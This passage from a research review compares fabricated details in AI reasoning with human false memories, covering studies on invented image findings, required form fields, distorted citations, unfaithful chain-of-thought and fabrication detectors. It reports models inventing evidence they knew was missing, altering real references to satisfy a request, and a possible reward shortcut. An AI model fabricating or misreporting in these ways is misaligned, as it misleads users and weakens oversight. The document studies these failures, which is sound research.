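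Both instructions reduced mirages but had serious drawbacks. The instruction to abstain led the model to reject more than a third of the valid images. In recognition-test terms, much of the improvement may have been a change in bias, because the model became more likely to decline whether or not it had good evidence. An instruction to answer directly doubled the rate of mirages, from 44.7% to 89.9%.

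After training, most of the remaining errors occurred when the model was given the right kind of image but not the correct one. In the main test, Qwen2.5-VL 7B produced mirages for 24.4% of such images, compared with 3.5% of images from an unrelated field and 0.4% of blank ones. A chest X-ray from another patient is much like a lure in a memory test, because it fits the question in every respect except that it is the wrong X-ray.

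The rates are probably too high, because people who checked a sample confirmed only about 60% of the mirages that the grading model had flagged. The ranking of the five versions they checked stayed the same after correction, so the comparisons are more reliable than the individual rates.

Imputation also may not be the whole explanation. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on models' internal activity, which suggest that some mirages involve a false internal image while others come directly from the wording of the question.

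### Forms with no place for "unknown"

Models often have to fill in a form instead of writing prose, so that another program can use the result. A field may accept only "positive", "negative" or "mixed". *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models enter when the input doesn't contain the information needed to fill in a field.

For one set of inputs, Usman asked 13 models how people were reacting to 40 social media posts. Each post came with figures such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The models answered in ordinary prose, on a form that let them mark each field "insufficient evidence" or leave it blank, or on a form that required an opinion, a list of themes and a representative reaction. The table gives the share of responses that described reactions the model couldn't have seen.

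| Model | Prose | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, 98% of its answers stated that it had no reply data. When it had to fill in required fields for the same question about the same post, it invented a reaction in all 40 cases. It must therefore have been able to detect that the replies were missing.

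The 100% needs some interpretation because the required form's opinion field had no valid entry for missing data. A model could avoid inventing an opinion only by breaking the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this every time and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the form. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39 of 53 cases. These refusals show that the models had an alternative, though many programs would treat such a reply as a failure.

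An "insufficient evidence" option stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing reactions, but it did little for most of the other models. The open models had mostly invented reactions in prose too, where they were free to say they had no data. Usman also ran five of the open models with software that limited their output to valid entries, including "insufficient evidence". In about 200 trials, they never entered that phrase or a blank for the opinion, the themes or the quoted reaction. They did enter the phrase 12 times for the level of controversy, so they were able to produce it.

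**A direct instruction was less reliable.** Usman told models not to infer people's opinions and to state when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the prose task, this reduced inventions from 39% to 4%. On the required form, it made no difference for GPT-5.5 and three open models. It eliminated inventions in another open model, Phi-4, while Claude Opus 4.8 rarely invented anything with or without it. With only ten trials per model, the test could have missed a modest effect. Still, success with such an instruction in prose doesn't guarantee that it will work on a form.

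Another test used customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. When every field was required, GPT-5.5 entered a mood for the customer in all 20 cases, often "frustrated", and listed invented complaints in 3. It never invented a quotation, and instead wrote that no quote was available. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-5.5 quotes customers it never heard.

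The mood entries are less clearly fabricated than the invented reactions. "Probably frustrated" would be a fair inference about a customer with a high-priority problem and three earlier contacts, but the form had no room for "probably". A reader would see only "frustrated" and could easily assume that someone had listened to the call.

The same model could also behave differently on the two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented reactions to 90% of the posts but never made up anything about a customer. Whether a model fabricates on one kind of form is therefore weak evidence of what it will do on another.

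The required form resembles the interviews in which people had to invent answers about a film clip and usually knew they were guessing. GPT-5.5's prose answers and its refusal to make up quotations suggest that it had also detected that data were missing. Allowing it to report this fixed the problem, as one would expect if it had been guessing. The open models invented reactions even when they were free to answer that they didn't know, so the form's pressure to give an answer can't be the main cause for them.

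Some people in those interviews later remembered their guesses as part of the film. Usman didn't test whether a model later relies on its own entry. That would be worth testing, because as soon as a model enters a guess such as "frustrated" in a form, the program that receives it can have no sign that it was a guess.

### Changing facts to meet a requirement

A requirement in the prompt can also conflict with facts that a model already knows. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for well-known journal articles on 25 topics in computer science. Computer scientists publish much of their best-known work at conferences, so the request was often hard to meet. The prompt also required the models to fill in every field of each reference, including the volume and page numbers. Each model produced 250 references with reasoning and 250 with little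 or none.

| | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not in a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Paper that doesn't exist | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

With reasoning, both models broke the journal rule much less often, but they altered the details of real papers about twice as often. For example, one reference listed *Autoformer*, a conference paper, as a journal article with a volume and page numbers. Both models also invented papers more often, although the increase for GPT-5.2 was small enough to be due to chance. Of the 57 papers that the models invented while reasoning, 25 were surveys or reviews, which could plausibly exist on almost any topic.

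Niimi concludes that reasoning replaces honest rule-breaking with distortions that are harder to detect. That is true of some references, but it leaves out the increase in references with none of the three kinds of error. If those errors don't overlap, the share of such references rose from about 12% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from 21% to 49% for Gemini. Some of these references may still have had minor errors. Even so, reasoning seems to have helped both models find real journal articles much more often than it led them to disguise conference papers.

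These references came from parametric knowledge, so most of the errors are false claims about the world, not fabricated evidence about an input. Niimi didn't analyse the reasoning traces, and it isn't known whether the models decided to change a reference or misremembered it. But the study shows that a model can alter a detail to satisfy a request, even when the altered version is no more typical than the original. Typicality alone wouldn't predict this.

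### Invented connections in a complete list

The graph-colouring experiments by Heyman and Zylberberg, by contrast, removed nothing from the input. The prompt listed every connection between the points, and "impossible" was an acceptable answer. The models still invented connections, most often between the highest-numbered points.

Heyman and Zylberberg also looked for evidence that didn't depend on reading the traces. They made 400 graphs, each with eight points numbered 0 to 7, that could be coloured with four colours. Points 6 and 7 were never connected, but connecting them would have made each graph impossible to colour with four. If a model reasons as though 6 and 7 are connected, it should wrongly answer "impossible" more often on these graphs.

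The researchers compared these results with those from a second set of 400 colourable graphs, which had similar numbers of connections but no special role for points 6 and 7. Nearly all the models made more errors on this set than on the colourable graphs in the original test, which generally had fewer connections, and still more on the graphs designed around the missing connection. The invented connections therefore probably caused many of the wrong answers.

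The designed graphs may also have been harder in some other way. A stronger test would keep each graph the same and renumber its points so that the crucial missing connection was between points 0 and 1 instead. If the errors became less common, the numbering would have to be the cause.

In larger graphs with 12 points, numbered 0 to 11, the two models tested most often connected points 10 and 11. In the version about friendships, they most often described Kathy and Larry, the last two people, as friends. The error moved with the end of the list, so it can't come from something the models had learned about the numbers 6 and 7 or about George and Heather.

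As with the smaller graphs, no everyday schema explains this pattern. Imputation doesn't explain it either, because no value was missing. These inventions are also evidence against the idea that models add details only when there are signs that the writer left something out.

Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that reasoning models may not properly distinguish the prompt from their own unfinished reasoning, which is less reliable than the prompt. They propose marking the two kinds of text differently inside the model, if developers don't already do so. A failure to distinguish them would fit the finding that models often attribute their own words to the user.

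Such confusion could explain how an invented connection persists, but not why it so often involves the last two points. Heyman and Zylberberg think models may represent higher-numbered items less distinctly and so mix them up more easily. The order of the list might also matter. The sample prompts list connections in numerical order, so a connection between 6 and 7 comes last whenever it exists, and a model may have learned to associate the end of such a list with that connection. Shuffling the list would test this.

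## How often fabrications appear in ordinary reasoning, and what follows from them

Researchers have also audited reasoning and answers that nobody altered. The fabrication rates they report range from a fraction of one percent to more than half, partly because they count different things. Suppose a model fabricates 5% of its checkable claims and makes 20 such claims per trace. If the fabrications are independent, 64% of its traces will contain at least one, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. The share of final answers that contain one could be lower than either figure. A rate per claim therefore can't be compared with a rate per trace or per answer.

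### Claims about molecules

The chemistry study by Li and colleagues, which found the invented nitrogen atoms, mainly counted claims. Chemistry suits this kind of audit because a program can check a claim such as "the molecule contains a carboxylic acid" against the molecule's structure. The researchers' software searches a trace for names of chemical groups from a fixed list of terms and synonyms. It then turns each name into a structural pattern and looks for an exact match in the relevant molecules, so no language model has to judge the claim.

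One of the researchers, a chemist, checked 257 of the extracted claims without knowing which model had written them or what the software's results were. The software's results were correct for 249 (96.9%). Nobody measured how many claims the software missed, so the rates cover only claims phrased in ways it recognises.

Li and colleagues followed one model, Chem-R, through its training:

| Stage | Claims fabricated |
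|---|---|
| General model, before chemistry training | 34.7% |
| After supervised training on chemistry reasoning | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer | 22.6% |
| After further reinforcement learning that also checked the trace | 4.3% |

Rewarding only the answer didn't help, which makes sense because two responses with the same correct molecule earned the same reward, even if one of them included fabricated chemistry. In the last stage, a correct answer earned its accuracy reward only if the software found no fabricated claim in the trace. Fabrications fell sharply, and the model did its chemistry tasks about as well as before.

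The 4.3% may be too favourable, because the same software set the reward and measured the result. Li and colleagues also noticed that after the last stage, the model wrote its complete answer inside the trace more often (22% of the time, up from 14%), which may be a shortcut. The software accepts any group that appears in the model's own answer, so a model that chooses a molecule early can easily write claims that match it, even if the molecule is wrong.

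### Questions that the documents don't answer

A more familiar task for enterprise users is answering questions about a set of documents. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on it. Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, filled a database with made-up facts and generated documents from it with templates, so software could score every answer against the database. Some questions asked about something that wasn't in any document, or about a detail that a particular document left out. Any specific answer to these questions was a fabrication.

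With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model made up answers to 1.19% of these questions, while other leading models did so for 5% to 7%. The fabrication rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested made up answers to more than 10% of the questions.

A model could be good at the task overall and still fabricate often. In one set of runs at the shortest length, GLM 4.5 answered 97% of all questions correctly and fabricated answers to 1.6% of the unanswerable ones. Qwen3 235B answered 89% of all questions correctly but fabricated answers to 23% of the unanswerable ones. Accuracy and fabrication therefore need to be measured separately, like hits and false alarms in a memory test.

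### Three facts about a stranger

The clearest audit of models filling gaps with stereotypes is *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026), which examined personal assistants. The researchers gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users. For example, a user might be a software engineer who had been rock climbing and whose cat had knocked over a coffee. The models then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift for the user or describing their apartment.

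Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't one of the 12 models, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims by whether they restated a fact, went one common-sense step beyond it, relied on a stereotype about the user's job or social group, or had no basis. A person independently labelled 400 of the claims and agreed with Claude on 89.8% of them. On average, 41.6% of a model's claims relied on a stereotype or had no basis, and no model had a rate below 35%.

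| Task | Restated a fact | Stereotype | No basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's apartment | 15.0% | 19.8% | 38.0% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 7.8% | 40.4% |
| Identify what stresses the user most | 22.0% | 9.1% | 30.7% |
| Plan a weekend trip | 26.0% | 10.2% | 28.5% |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 4.5% | 24.0% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 40.0% | 8.8% | 18.3% |

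Stereotypes made up 10.5% of claims on average, but this is probably a low estimate of how often schemas filled in missing evidence, because the category covers only assumptions about a kind of person. Claude put "warm lighting, comfortable seating, a few plants" in the group with no basis, although these details are typical of descriptions of apartments. Similarly, letters of recommendation usually praise someone's leadership, whoever they are about. Schemas for apartments and letters could explain many of these claims.

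The comparison between users is better evidence. Some users matched a stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and others defied one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. The models went beyond the evidence in 44.8% of claims about the first group and 37.0% of claims about the second, and the rate was higher for the first group in all 12 models. Schema theories predict this, because facts that fit a familiar type bring its other features to mind. However, the two groups had different facts, so something about those facts besides their fit with a stereotype may have contributed.

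Many of these claims aren't fabricated evidence in the strict sense, because they come from finished responses rather than traces, and some include a "probably". Asking a model to describe an apartment the user has never described also invites some invention. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could infer and link each inference to its evidence, Claude rejected only 0.7% to 4.6% of the results. This fits the prediction that asking for a source reduces additions, although listing safe inferences is also easier than describing an unseen home.

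### Why an audit can't identify the cause

An audit doesn't vary the input, so it can't tell apart the possible causes of a fabrication. Chem-R might name a carboxylic acid because similar molecules usually have one, because it suggested the group earlier in the trace, or because its training favoured explanations that sound thorough. The audit would count one fabricated claim in each case.

The effect of the last training stage also doesn't establish what causes fabrication, because a reward that reduces fabrication may work whatever the cause.

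In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. When a model answers yes to both, at least one argument must contain a false fact or a faulty step. A consistent preference for one answer suggests that the model settled on the answer first and built the argument to fit it.

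This happened at rates of up to 13% in released models, but 0.37% in DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their evidence for a built-in preference for yes or no as preliminary. If models do have this preference, that supports the prediction that additions favour a conclusion the model already holds. But as in the bibliography study, any false facts in these arguments are errors about the world, not fabricated evidence.

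### Whether a false fact spoils the answer

In chemistry, fabricated claims were almost unrelated to wrong answers. When Chem-R had to produce a molecule from a written description, 35% of all its traces and nearly a third of those that led to exactly the right molecule contained at least one fabricated claim.

An experiment on 669 correct responses suggests why. Li and colleagues replaced the names of chemical groups with wrong ones, either in the model's trace or in the question. Changing the trace made 5.1% of the answers wrong, while changing the question made 41.3% wrong. The model seems to have taken this information mainly from the question rather than from its own trace.

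The rest of the trace affected the answers more than the named groups did. In a larger set of responses, replacing the trace with one about another molecule changed about 30% of the correct answers. Chem-R also drafts pieces of molecules in chemical notation, and corrupting those drafts made about twice as many answers wrong as corrupting the named groups did.

**Models have less to rely on when they answer factual questions.** In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer each question 100 times without looking anything up, and used web search to check the facts mentioned in each reasoning trace. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, another set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

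Hard questions could produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared traces for the same question. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its success rate without them, and fitted a line for each dataset. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the SimpleQA-Verified line passes through zero, a question the model gets right 50% of the time without false facts would drop to 42% with them. That is a much smaller relative drop than in the raw figures, so question difficulty probably explains much of the raw gap.

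Even the smaller effect may be partly an artefact. A success rate based on a few traces is noisy, and noise in the rate on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line. Suppose false facts did no harm, the true success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and each rate without false facts came from ten traces, the minimum allowed. The expected slope would be

(1/12) / (1/12 + 1/60) ≈ 0.83

where 1/12 is the variance of the true rates and 1/60 is the average variance added by sampling. With 50 traces per question it would be 0.96. Many of the groups were probably larger than ten, so noise may not explain the whole effect, but the slope alone can't establish how much harm a false fact does.

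**Inserting a false fact is a more direct test.** In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) cut off correct reasoning traces from nine open models at various points, added a false statement and let each model continue. In one problem, about placing the digit 5 in front of a two-digit number, the inserted text gave a false rule about multiplying such numbers by nine. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem.

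The models usually recovered, and larger ones did better. Insertions near the start of a trace did more damage than later ones. Recovery also made traces 11% to 66% longer in eight of the nine models.

Results for a clinical note would probably be less encouraging. The researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, and the false statements may have stood out because a different model wrote them. The false rule about multiplication also conflicted with the problem, whereas invented crackles would fit a note about a patient with pneumonia. Similarly, no test result contradicted Gemini's invented FLT3 mutation.

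The tone of a trace also seems to affect how a model continues it. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace so far, accuracy fell more consistently than after a false fact. The paraphrases removed much of the hesitation, and the models continued in the same assured style. About 8% of their next sentences expressed doubt, compared with 15% in ordinary traces. A model that has just stated a guess as a finding may therefore be less likely to question it.

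**A fabrication can also outlast the conversation.** In a pilot with two fictional users, Sun and colleagues had models update a stored profile over eight rounds. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred traits per user. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after one user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The models were instructed to keep earlier traits, which makes the totals hard to interpret but doesn't explain why no model withdrew a trait when the user contradicted it.

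### Memorising fabrications during training

Training can make a model more likely to repeat its own false statements. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models on factual questions, basing the reward only on the final answer. In their illustration, a model says Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts the claim and then answers the question correctly. The reward reinforces the whole response, including the false claim.

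The researchers collected false facts from traces that had ended in correct answers. They turned each one into a multiple-choice question, with the false fact among the options, and tracked how often the model chose it. For a false fact *h*, the memorisation score was

m(h) = average recall of h after the model trained on it − recall of h just before

The score averaged 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false facts from questions the models never trained on, so general drift during training can't explain the difference. The models also became less likely to abstain when asked about the facts they had been rewarded for.

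Retracted and unretracted facts scored almost the same, differing by at most 0.18 points in every model on the one set of questions where the researchers could test this. A retraction may keep the current answer correct while the training update still strengthens the false statement.

An increase of five points is modest, and choosing a false option in a test doesn't mean that a model will state it unprompted. But the models also assigned a higher probability to the false facts after training on them, which makes the result more convincing. They had many false facts to memorise, since between 27% and 55% of the sentences in their reasoning contained one.

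This result resembles the interviews in which people later remembered answers they had been forced to invent, especially if the interviewer had confirmed them. The interviewer endorsed the invention itself, whereas the models were rewarded for a correct answer that happened to come with one. In both cases, the person or model can later treat a guessed detail as knowledge. Some of the expectations a model uses to fill gaps may therefore come from its own earlier mistakes.

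### Does reasoning increase fabrication?

Some researchers argue that reasoning models fabricate more than other models. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 names for things that don't exist, such as "urodynamic carotid stenosis", by recombining parts of real names. They asked models what the terms meant, or when and where they originated, and counted a hallucination whenever a model didn't decline to answer.

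When asked what the made-up terms meant, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 32B gave a meaning for 67% of them, compared with 26% for Llama 3.1 8B and 9% for Qwen3 8B. But the highest rate, 87%, came from Gemma 3 12B, which the researchers did not class as a reasoning model. Raising GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning effort from low to medium also seemed to help, reducing the rate from 55% to 41% for meanings and from 73% to 44% for places. These figures exclude responses that never reached a final answer, and the model often ran out of room at medium effort, so the improvement may partly reflect which responses were counted.

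The models in such comparisons differ in size, data and training, so reasoning may not be what separates them. Yu and colleagues set out what a fair test would require. A single change, such as turning on reasoning in the same model, would have to improve reasoning ability *R* and reduce factual reliability *F*, each by more than a margin chosen in advance:

ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

A review of 58 sources found none that established a trade-off between reasoning ability and factual accuracy. One source compared 12 pairs of systems. All four that combined supervised training with reinforcement learning improved on two factual tests, while the three trained with reinforcement learning alone got worse on one of them. Their data and rewards also differed, so it's unclear which change was responsible. Other sources compared different models or never measured reasoning ability separately. The trade-off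 is therefore unproven, but it hasn't been ruled out.

Reasoning can also help models recall facts. All three models that Gekhman and colleagues tested were more likely to recall correct facts with reasoning on. Part of the benefit didn't depend on what the reasoning trace contained. Filling Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with only "Let me think", repeated many times, raised its accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 20.6% to 26.2%.

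In the earlier experiments on altered competition problems and bibliographies, reasoning helped in some respects and hurt in others, but neither experiment counted fabrications in the traces.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that longer traces are more likely to contain at least one fabrication because they make more claims. Length doesn't determine the rate per claim, however. Chem-R's rate fell sharply in its last training stage while its traces stayed about as long. Turning reasoning off wouldn't settle the dispute, because it leaves no trace to audit. A better test would give one model the same clinical notes with several limits on reasoning length, and count the fabricated findings per claim and per trace.

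## Detecting fabrications from the reasoning text alone

People who read a model's reasoning often can't check it against the input. A pharmacist, for example, might receive a treatment plan without the patient's notes. Courts face a similar problem when the only evidence of a crime is someone's memory of it, so psychologists have looked for signs of false memory in the account itself. Four of these signs have a counterpart in models: the account's level of detail, the person's confidence, whether the account stays the same when repeated, and where the person says a detail came from.

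### Richness of detail

*How to Tell If a Particular Memory Is True or False* (Bernstein and Loftus, 2009) describes a technique that relies on memories of real events being more detailed. A rater scores a statement on 19 criteria, such as logical structure, unusual details and spontaneous corrections. In a review of 37 studies, the amount of detail was the criterion that best distinguished true statements from false ones, but the differences in controlled experiments were fairly small.

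Average differences between true and false memories may be little help in judging a single memory, because suggestion and imagination can make a false memory vivid too. Bernstein and Loftus conclude that it may be virtually impossible to tell reliably whether a particular memory is true without independent corroboration.

Observers do little better than chance at telling false memories from true ones. *Do False Memories Look Real?* describes an earlier study in which people watched videos of others recalling true and false emotional events. They correctly identified 60% of the false memories and 53% of the true ones, when guessing would give 50%. They therefore labelled 47% of the true memories false, so if they saw equal numbers of each, only 56% of the memories they called false were false (60 out of 107).

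There is less reason to expect this sign to work for a model. Perception gives people details they would otherwise have to imagine, but a model can write "crackles at the base of the right lung" just as easily whether or not the note contains those words. Researchers who compared the invented descriptions of missing images with genuine ones also found that they looked alike.

The closest test on reasoning traces used stylistic features. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) built a detector called TRACT that compares ten traces for the same problem. It is more likely to flag a hallucination if the traces contain many questions, contain more hedging as they go on, or share little vocabulary.

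Researchers usually score such detectors by their AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. TRACT scored between 45% and 84%, depending on the model and the task.

Those scores are for wrong answers, and hedging could be a misleading sign of fabricated evidence. The hedged sentence "Crackles would be expected in pneumonia" is honest, while the fabrication, "crackles support pneumonia," sounds more settled. In people, richness of detail does not reliably show whether a single memory is true. It is largely untested on reasoning traces, although the image descriptions suggest that it would fail there too.

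### Confidence

Confidence is usually a good sign that a person is right. In *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, Koriat (2018) argues that this is because people tend to get most questions right, both in life and in experiments. Koriat compiled 16 experiments that also included questions that people tended to get wrong. On those questions, people were more confident when wrong than when right.

In one of the experiments, which tested memory for sentences, people who had read that a hungry python caught a mouse might later accept a sentence saying it ate the mouse. People who made this kind of mistake were more confident than those who avoided it.

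*Confidence and memory* (Roediger and DeSoto, 2014) found the same problem with typical items. People studied words from several categories, but the lists left out the five words that people most often name for each category. A list of birds might include "ostrich" but not "robin". *Often Wrong but Never in Doubt* (DeSoto, 2011) gives figures from the pair's then-unpublished work. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.70 for the 150 studied words but −0.54 for the 50 omitted typical words. Among the omitted words, those people judged most confidently tended to be the ones they most often got wrong.

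These correlations compare words, not people, and Roediger and DeSoto found a negative relationship with only some methods of analysis. The average ratings in another word-list experiment, which Koriat reanalysed, are easier to interpret:

| | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the list | 72 | 54 |
| Strongly related words not on the list | 58 | 65 |

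Someone who doesn't know which words were on the list can't tell which row applies. Confident answers will still usually be right, because most of what people recall is true. Koriat cites a review of more than 100 word-list studies in which about 90% of the words people freely recalled had been on the list. But confidence is least reliable for related words that were not on the list, and these are the closest match to the crackles.

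In Koriat's explanation, people consider several cues and become more confident the more those cues agree. This resembles asking a model the same question several times and trusting its most frequent answer. For the patient with pneumonia, the fever, the cough and the diagnosis all suggest crackles, but none of them shows that anyone examined the patient.

**Models can also be confident when they are wrong.** In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) started with trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They put these questions in a slightly distracting prompt, such as one from a child asking for help with a school project. In 10% to 40% of the resulting new mistakes, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%.

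The researchers measured certainty partly from the probabilities the model gave its words, which a reader of the trace usually can't see. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make this measure less useful. About 20% of the original Mistral model's mistakes had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's had a probability of at least 0.9.

High confidence therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy in either people or models. The evidence that higher confidence can go with lower accuracy for typical missing items is stronger for people, because the experiments on models used trivia questions rather than questions about details missing from an input.

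### Consistency across retellings and samples

Liars may contradict themselves when they retell a story, but a person who sincerely believes a false memory has no lie to keep track of. Repetition can even help create the memory. Bernstein and Loftus describe an experiment in which people tried to recall four childhood events, including getting lost in a shopping mall, which had never happened. Over three interviews a week apart, 25% came to believe it had. In *False memories in forensic psychology*, Pérez-Mata and Diges (2024) report that typically about 15% of adults come to believe in a plausible false event, and more than 35% do when interviewers also have them imagine it.

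Part of this problem doesn't arise with models, because researchers can run the same prompt many times without showing the model its earlier answers. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used repeated runs to look for invented facts. They had GPT-3 write encyclopedia articles on 238 topics, mostly people, and then generated 20 more versions of each. In one variant of their method, a language model checks whether each new version supports a given sentence from the original article. The sentence's suspicion score is roughly the share of versions that don't support it. The method assumes that invented details vary more between versions than facts the model has learned.

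Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured this variation in meaning instead of wording. They drew ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as one answer. They then calculated the entropy, which is higher when the answers are spread over more groups:

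SE = −Σ p ln p

In its simplest version, semantic entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over groups of answers with the same meaning, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. The natural logarithm gives the entropy in nats. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 79%, compared with 69% for a version that treated different wordings as different answers.

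Suppose someone asks a model ten times about a patient whose note gives neither a temperature nor any chest findings:

| Ten answers | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five different temperatures, two answers each | −5 × 0.2 ln 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Nine "crackles", one "no chest examination recorded" | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.33 |
| Nine "no chest examination recorded", one "crackles" | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.33 |
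| Ten "crackles" | −1 ln 1 | 0 |

The invented temperatures stand out, but the crackles look reliable. In the second row, the only answer that disagrees is correct. The second and third rows have the same entropy because the formula uses only the group sizes, not which group is right.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they acknowledge that it "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". Advice to users can omit this limit. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for clinical work and describes agreement between samples as a sign that an answer is more trustworthy, but such a gate would not catch the crackles.

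### Do typical fabrications recur?

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in its main answer and in all 15 samples. They compared how well several methods detected these errors and errors that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models and two sets of factual questions.

| Detection method | Errors that varied | Errors that always recurred |
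|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Probability of the answer's words | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 67–85% | 53–75% |

Semantic entropy did worse partly because of how Tan and colleagues selected the recurring errors. They chose errors on which the samples agreed, and semantic entropy measures disagreement. The other two methods also did worse, which is more informative.

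Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but recurring errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Recurring errors would therefore make up a larger share of mistakes as models grow. The largest models in this comparison had 70 and 72 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best models now in use.

Simhi and colleagues tested whether confident mistakes recur when the prompt changes by comparing the child's prompt with one about two students preparing for a test. They divided the number of questions with a confident mistake under both prompts by the number with one under either. For Llama on one set of trivia questions, this overlap was 27%, compared with 4% for equally large sets of mistakes chosen at random. Rephrasing a question may therefore leave many confident mistakes in place.

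**A second model's answers could expose many errors that the first model repeats.** When Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. A second model might help less with the crackles, which both models have probably learned to associate with pneumonia.

None of these experiments measured how typical the errors were, so they show that some errors recur, but not that schema-consistent ones recur more often than others. When medical images were missing, the invented diagnoses varied, but some came up repeatedly. Variation between a model's samples is therefore a useful warning of fabrication, and people can't provide it in the same way. For both models and people, agreement is weak evidence that a detail is real.

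### Detecting wrong answers or fabricated input

Most of these detectors look for false answers, not fabricated evidence. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that came with some of their questions because models made too few mistakes when they could read them. Their results therefore concern a model's stored knowledge, not whether it reports a document accurately. The trivia questions that Tan, Simhi and their colleagues used also came without a source text.

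Zollicoffer and colleagues tested whether detectors respond to the reasoning or only to the final answer. They collected ten traces per problem from five models on four sets of reasoning problems. In one test, they replaced every final answer with the correct one but left the reasoning unchanged. In the other, they deleted the steps that stated the answer.

The semantic entropy detector scored exactly 50% in the first test for every model and every set of problems, because all ten traces ended in the same answer and there was no disagreement to measure. In the second test, it scored between 54% and 80% on competition mathematics. RACE, a detector meant to assess the reasoning as well, also depended on how the traces ended. On graduate-level science questions answered by Gemma 3 27B, it scored 24% in the first test and 59% in the second.

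TRACT's scores barely changed between the tests in most cases. This is partly by design, since TRACT calculates a score only after removing the steps that state the answer. Zollicoffer and colleagues note that passing both tests doesn't prove that a detector checks the logic of each step.

The tests also couldn't show whether a detector notices fabricated evidence. Each trace kept a label based on whether its original answer was right, and nobody marked individual statements as supported or invented. A trace that cites invented crackles but correctly diagnoses pneumonia would count as good, so flagging it would lower a detector's score.

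One version of semantic entropy checks individual statements. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into claims and had a model write questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. On these 150 claims, the method beat asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true.

In a medical trace, a model might turn the claim about crackles into the question "What did auscultation reveal?", which assumes that somebody listened to the chest. It could then answer "crackles" every time. Asking whether the note reports auscultation would avoid this assumption, but the model would need to see the note to answer.

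Detection is also harder when a company releases only a summary of the trace, as Google does for Gemini. Yu and colleagues point out that readers can't tell from a summary what happened in the steps it leaves out. The summary could also omit the questions and hedges that TRACT counts.

### Asking where a detail came from

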